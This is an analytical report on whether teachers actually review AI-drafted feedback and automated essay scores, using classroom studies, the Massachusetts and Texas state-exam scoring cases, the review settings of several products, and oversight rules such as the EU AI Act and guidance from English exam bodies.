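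The Michigan trial allows a closer comparison because the researchers interviewed the assistants and logged their work. The assistants said they made up their own minds before checking the AI's judgment, yet they probably missed at least a quarter of its errors. They may have described their method honestly but applied it less thoroughly near the end of a pile of essays.

Tutoria's logs are harder to reconcile with the interviews. Almost all the teachers who spoke about checking in the English and American school studies thought it was important, but nearly half of Tutoria's teachers never edited a draft. Both findings can be true because they come from different people and a teacher can check a draft without editing it. Still, the gap is wide enough that teachers' support for oversight shouldn't be taken as evidence that it happens.

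Center for Assessment's *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment* raises the possibility that teachers without time to review feedback for all their students "may be blindly trusting" it. This is plausible, and a survey could estimate how often it happens. Teachers asked whether they usually check might feel pressure to say yes, so it would be better to ask whether they read the student's work before sending their last AI-written comment. Surveys could also ask how often colleagues send drafts unread, since the English teachers found it easier to imagine carelessness in others than in themselves. A record of what teachers did would be better evidence than either answer, but both would be more informative than another estimate of hours saved.

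### What students think about work their teacher hasn't read

There is less evidence on students' views. Gallup's 2025 report cites a separate survey in which 39% of school students thought teachers should be allowed to use AI for things like grading and 31% disagreed. More of them, 51%, would allow it for lesson planning. The grading question didn't specify whether the teacher would also read the work, so students may have had different arrangements in mind.

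A science teacher in the Colleague AI pilot asked an eleventh-grade class whether AI could grade all of their work, and every student said no. They wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions, and feared that the AI would treat their work like a checklist. The same students liked the idea of using it to check their work before handing it in. The teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than his or her own, so accuracy doesn't seem to have been the issue, at least for the teacher.

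Doyle and colleagues heard similar views from nine students aged 13 to 17 at two English schools. The students had only heard the tool described. A school staff member sat in on the online discussions, which may have made the students more polite about their teachers. One said it would be demotivating to know "that no one's ever going to check it". Others said that an AI would not know how they learned. A teacher in the study predicted that students would stop putting effort into their writing if they thought it was going straight into a machine.

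If that is right, a student whose teacher doesn't read their essay might put less effort into the next one, even if the AI's feedback was quick and accurate. Neither study measured effort, so this remains a prediction. Researchers could test it by telling some students that their teacher had read their work and others that only the AI had.

Students also saw advantages in AI feedback when the realistic alternative was a hurried or late comment from a teacher. One said that a teacher with 30 pieces to mark in a couple of days might rush, and that AI feedback could be more thorough. In the American pilot, an English class was delighted by the prospect of getting feedback quickly instead of waiting the usual two or three weeks. Some struggling students gained confidence from having their work looked at before they shared it.

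The students objected mostly to teachers not reading their work, and much less to AI writing the comments. A teacher who reads an essay properly and then sends the AI draft unchanged would meet most of these objections, but one who carefully rewrites the draft without opening the essay would not. Learnlab lets teachers label their feedback as AI-assisted, but the label would be the same in both cases. Students also can't tell from the comment itself whether the teacher read their essay, because an AI-written comment can mention their jokes too.

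## Case reports, product settings and official rules

Students may well assume that their teacher has read the feedback they receive. An American engineering teacher learned this when a student thanked him for a comment he had neither written nor seen. His case and two involving state exams show how people notice problems with AI feedback or marks outside a research study.

### Thanked for an unread comment

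In *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (2026), Swanson describes returning from two days of field trips in 2024 to about 450 ungraded assignments. He would normally have marked them "credit" or "no credit", which doesn't help a student who has been practising something wrongly. So he built a tool that graded work against his rubric and drafted a comment, and he set it to return both automatically.

A student told Swanson that an encouraging comment had motivated him to redo and resubmit an assignment. Swanson had no complaint about the comment's accuracy, but the student wrongly believed that his teacher had judged the work. In April 2026 Swanson removed auto-return. The tool now shows every draft on a review screen, where he can edit, reject or return the feedback "in one pass".

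The problem became known only because the student was pleased enough to mention it. An expert comparing the comments with the assignments would have found nothing wrong with this comment.

Students also found mistakes. The tool sometimes took off points for work it had missed, usually because a screenshot cut off the edge of a page or the writing was too faint to read. Swanson says students are much quicker to challenge the AI than to tell him he was wrong. If that is true elsewhere, telling students that AI drafted their grade will lead them to report more of its errors, or at least the ones that lowered their grades.

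This is one teacher's account of a tool he built himself, and it can't show how closely he reads the drafts now. He writes that review can't mean glancing at a score and clicking approve, but no feature he describes on the new screen would prevent that. If he came back to 450 drafts again, spending 30 seconds on each would take three and three-quarter hours.

### A zero that should have been a six

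In Massachusetts, a computer trained on human-scored essays gives most essays in the state's MCAS tests their first score. In summer 2025 the state sent districts their preliminary results and gave them time to report problems. In mid-July a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't fit the essays, and told the principal and district leaders.

Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, then looked at three essays herself. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), two were off by one and two points. The third had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it 6. The state alerted its contractor, Cognia, which investigated and made sure the affected essays were rescored. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had received wrong scores because of what the state called a temporary technical issue. (The same article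 gives an average of one or two students per affected district, but 1,400 essays in 145 districts would be nearly ten each.)

The state already had people checking the computer's scores. Under the rules in Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a person also scores 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8 and every essay in grade 10. If the faulty scores were spread evenly, people should have scored at least 140 of the affected essays. Yet the state says it learned of the fault during the period when districts could report problems.

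A sample like this is better for measuring overall agreement than for finding a rare fault. Among 75,000 essays with two scores, 140 faulty ones would be fewer than one in 500. If people and the computer normally differed by a point or more on even 5% of essays, the faulty ones would be hidden among 3,750 ordinary disagreements. They would have been easier to find by looking only at very large gaps, such as a 0 against a 6.

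The Lowell teacher had three things the sample lacked: knowledge of what her students could write, a score that was badly wrong, and someone to report it to before the results were final. A one-point error would probably have passed unnoticed. The case shows that a teacher can catch a fault that a state's quality checks had not found, but not how many smaller errors teachers miss.

Later accounts disagree about what the computer got wrong. A newsletter from the AI company ClassCloud reports that Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that students had lost points for quoting a passage without quotation marks. AI for Education's *AI + Education Weekly Update* says the quotation marks were there. If so, taking off points was plainly an error, but if they were missing, the scoring may just have been strict. Reading 1,000 essays at three minutes each would take 50 hours, which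 few districts could repeat every year.

### Paying for a second look in Texas

Texas has used automated scoring for written answers in its STAAR tests since December 2023, and people review about a quarter of the scores. The state stresses that the scoring program isn't generative AI. A district can ask for a person to rescore a test, and pays $50 only if the score doesn't change.

Requests to rescore written answers on Texas reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026. Of those answers, 58% were originally scored by a computer and 42% by a person.

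The corrections show only that both computer and human scoring produce errors that a second reader will change, not that the computer is less accurate than people. If people set only about a quarter of the original scores, their share of the corrections was higher than expected. But they may have been given the harder answers, and districts chose which tests to send back.

The fee makes it possible to put a price on each correction. If a share *p* of the tests that a district submits come back with a changed score, then

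cost per changed score = $50 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests, and 34% came back with a higher score, so each correction cost about $97. In KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), the Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City district reports 144 changes from 597 requests, or about $157 per change. These costs exclude the staff time spent choosing which tests to submit.

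Districts didn't choose which tests to submit for rescoring at random. Texas rates schools by how many students reach certain levels, and the state now rescores tests for free if they are one point short of the next level. One district therefore submitted tests that were two points short. Another, North East, submitted none because it concluded that rescoring wouldn't help its scores or ratings.

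This approach prioritizes reviews by how much a correction is worth to the school. Some of the errors found this way matter greatly to students, since one point can decide whether a student graduates. But a district has little reason to pay for a correction that leaves a student at the same level, and even less reason to question a score that is too high.

Rachel White, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas at Austin, sees the rise in requests as a sign that educators increasingly disagree with the scores. Requests may also have risen because checking cost less, as officials in some districts said the free rescores left them money to submit more tests. Her colleague David DeMatthews fears the opposite trend with automated scoring systems, telling The Austin Chronicle that "people stop checking". Texas districts have checked more each year so far, but money, ratings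 and a lot of press coverage gave them reasons to do so.

### What the products ask teachers to do

Most teachers don't build their own tools, so a company decides what they see on screen. The table compares four products as their makers describe them. Google's announcement is from February 2026 and Canvas's release is from April 2026. The Wayground and TeacherMatic pages are undated.

| Product | How the draft appears | Handling a whole class | Last step before students see it |
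|---|---|---|---|
| Google Classroom | The teacher clicks "Help me write" in a private comment | The announcement describes no bulk option | The teacher shares the comment |
| Canvas | The teacher clicks "Auto-Evaluate", which fills in every rating and comment | The guide shows one submission at a time | The teacher clicks "Submit Assessment", then releases the grade |
| Wayground | Each submission has a drafted score, a summary and a rubric breakdown | "Apply all grades" copies them to Google Classroom as drafts | The teacher returns the work in Google Classroom |
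| TeacherMatic | The tool drafts feedback on uploaded work | Teachers can upload many assignments together | The company says teachers review and refine the feedback |

Google's *Educators can now get help drafting personalized guidance on written assignments* (2026) describes a feature that drafts feedback only when the teacher asks for it. If she does nothing, the student gets no AI comment, as with FeedbackWriter's empty boxes. The feature is part of a paid edition and an add-on, so many schools that use Google Classroom won't have it.

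Canvas fills in much more at once. According to its maker, Instructure, one click applies a rating and a comment to every criterion in the rubric. The teacher can then change any of them or clear them all, but those she leaves alone remain.

Canvas also won't evaluate work if a criterion or rating in the rubric lacks a title or description. Teachers therefore have to do some of the work that helped in the Michigan trial, where clearer criteria probably made the AI's judgments easier to check. But the software can only require them to write something, so a vague description such as "Clear chronology" would be accepted.

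On Wayground, approving a grade takes less effort than looking at the work. Wayground puts an "Accept" button next to the drafted score, but the teacher has to click "View submission" to see what the student wrote. The cost model predicts that this layout will discourage checking. After applying the grades, the teacher still has to return the work in Google Classroom, which gives her another chance to stop a mistake, but she can complete all of these steps without opening a submission.

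The companies all say that teachers stay in charge. Instructure says instructors review, adjust and approve suggestions before release, and TeacherMatic's *Reimagining Feedback* calls its approach "Human-in-the-Loop". These statements describe what teachers are supposed to do. Neither Google's announcement nor TeacherMatic's page mentions a label telling students that AI drafted a comment, or a record of what the teacher changed.

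"Review" in a product guide can also mean little more than a click. Google says that another of its tools, which drafts class posts, "requires your review before posting", but software can't make anyone read a draft before clicking. Google is clearer on the help page for Classroom's AI features, where it instructs teachers to always check and refine generated content.

Software that can't send feedback is a firmer safeguard. In June, Google (2026) said its Gemini app couldn't enter grades or give private feedback directly in Classroom. This rules out auto-return through that app, but a teacher can still paste in text she hasn't read, and Google could lift the restriction in an update.

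Schools and universities can add their own settings. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Canvas IgniteAI* explains that the university keeps all of Canvas's AI features off until an instructor enables them for a course. This ensures that the instructor has chosen to use the tool, but it does not affect how they treat the drafts afterwards.

### Present, able to intervene, or shown to have checked

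Nearly all official rules on AI marking require human involvement, but they differ in how much. The weakest only require a person to take part in the decision. Others require that the person be able to step in, and a few require the person to examine the work.

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them while they are in use. According to The Art of Service's summary, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware of automation bias". A guide by SAIG explains that the school or university using the system must assign competent, trained people to oversee it.

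These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect days earlier and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, some feedback tools may not be covered, because Article 6 of the Act exempts certain systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A company could argue that drafting comments for a teacher counts as preparatory work.

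The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but knowing about a bias doesn't ensure that people resist it. A company might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen, but studies disagree on whether warnings help. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the way the Act divides responsibility between the makers and users of AI doesn't match the causes of the bias. In marking, for example, the company designs the screen, but the school decides how many essays a teacher has and when they are due. Either could meet its own obligations and still make careful review unlikely.

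The Act requires people to verify a system's output in one area, the remote identification of people from faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For marks that decide a student's future, the Act doesn't require even one such confirmation, only that a person be able to intervene. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW research institute in Germany, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

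England has different rules for different kinds of work. For qualifications such as GCSEs, *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from the exam regulator Ofqual, says that using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark does not comply with the regulator's rules. That leaves open how much a person has to do, since an examiner who spent all day approving an AI's marks would still formally be taking part.

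The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main exam boards, has a stricter rule for coursework that teachers mark themselves. Its guidance on AI in assessments says a person must review all of the work and decide what mark it deserves, whatever the AI suggests. That is almost exactly what review means, but a mark on a form doesn't prove that the teacher reviewed the work.

Everyday feedback falls under looser guidance from the Department for Education, which makes the person who produces a document, and their organisation, responsible for its quality. The department's product safety standards for generative AI mainly protect pupils from problems such as harmful content and poor data security, and hardly affect whether a teacher reads a draft comment.

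| Rule | What a person has to do | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Ofqual, regulated qualifications | Take some part in deciding the mark | Being present |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Being able to intervene |
| Joint Council for Qualifications, coursework | Review all the work and decide the mark | Checking, without proof |
| Massachusetts, grade 10 essays | Give every essay a score as well | Checking, with a record |

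The Massachusetts rule for grade 10 is the only one of the four that automatically leaves evidence, because the human scorer must give a score that the state can compare with the computer's. But it is expensive, since someone has to mark every essay, and it would be harder to apply to written comments.

A simpler step for universities is to ask teachers to tell students how AI is used and how its work is checked. The University of Southampton's *GenAI-assisted marking* advises staff to explain to students how AI will mark their work and how someone will check or moderate the marks. Swanson recommends telling students that AI drafts the comments and the teacher reviews them, instead of giving a vague warning that "AI may be used". A public promise to review AI's work may make some teachers feel more accountable, but it gives students no way to find out whether teachers kept it.

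### The case for caution, and what students would get otherwise

Copeland (2026), a quality assurance manager at Hult International Business School, argues for holding back in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, published in November on the higher education site Wonkhe. His main concern is that students come to university partly for their instructors' expertise, and feedback is one of the few ways they get it applied to their own work. They lose that if AI drafts the feedback and the instructor barely engages with it. He adds that universities risk their reputations, because research finds that many students distrust AI grading.

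Copeland's own example helps show when a careful instructor could still save time. She has 50 economics essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each. At 240 words a minute, reading the essays takes about five hours and ten minutes. If she types at 40 words a minute, writing the feedback takes another four hours and ten minutes. With AI drafts of the same length, she could read every essay and every draft in just under six hours. That would save about three and a half hours, minus the time she spent on corrections.

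That saving depends on short drafts. In a Cambridge study covered by Scottish Legal News (*AI grading risks ‘homogenised’ university marking, Cambridge study warns*), the AI's feedback was three to eight times as long as the original assessors'. If the drafts in Copeland's example were three times as long, reading them would take about two hours and the saving would fall to about two hours. At eight times the length, reading them would take five and a half hours, and she would have been quicker writing the feedback herself.

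In the Cambridge study, staff and students also found it hard to tell AI feedback from human assessors' feedback when the two were about the same length. Yet many students said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work, which suggests that the quality of the writing isn't what troubles them most. Swanson's student was happy with his comment because he thought it came from his teacher, and we don't know how he would have felt otherwise.

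Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI* covers a paper warning that educators' skill at giving feedback could also stagnate over time.

The main counterargument is that students might not get careful human feedback without AI. Swanson's students would have received only a "credit" or "no credit" and carried any misunderstanding into the next unit. For them, even an AI comment that no teacher had read could be an improvement, if it was correct.

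TeacherMatic, which has a product to sell, argues that late feedback harms students too, by reducing retention and motivation. It points to research on the "forgetting curve", which describes how quickly people forget what they have learned. That makes it plausible that students get more from feedback while they still remember the work, but it doesn't show how much they lose by waiting a week.

Human marking can also be wrong. No More Marking's *The ethics of AI assessment* puts a student's chance of getting their "true grade" in GCSE English Literature at only 52%. No More Marking sells assessment services, and a grade that isn't the true one may still be close to it. The figure is a good reason not to treat a teacher's mark as perfect when judging an AI, but it doesn't justify sending out AI marks that no teacher has read. If both make mistakes, students gain more from a second opinion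 than from replacing one marker with the other.

These replies are objections only to insisting on review when students would otherwise get feedback too late or not at all. The case for skipping review is strongest for low-stakes practice, and contributors to Times Higher Education make a similar distinction. They say AI has proved its value for quick feedback on low-stakes work. For assessments that count, they would first try it only after staff had released their own marks and feedback, and only with students who had opted in. The AI could then add something the marker had missed, but it couldn't save any marking time.
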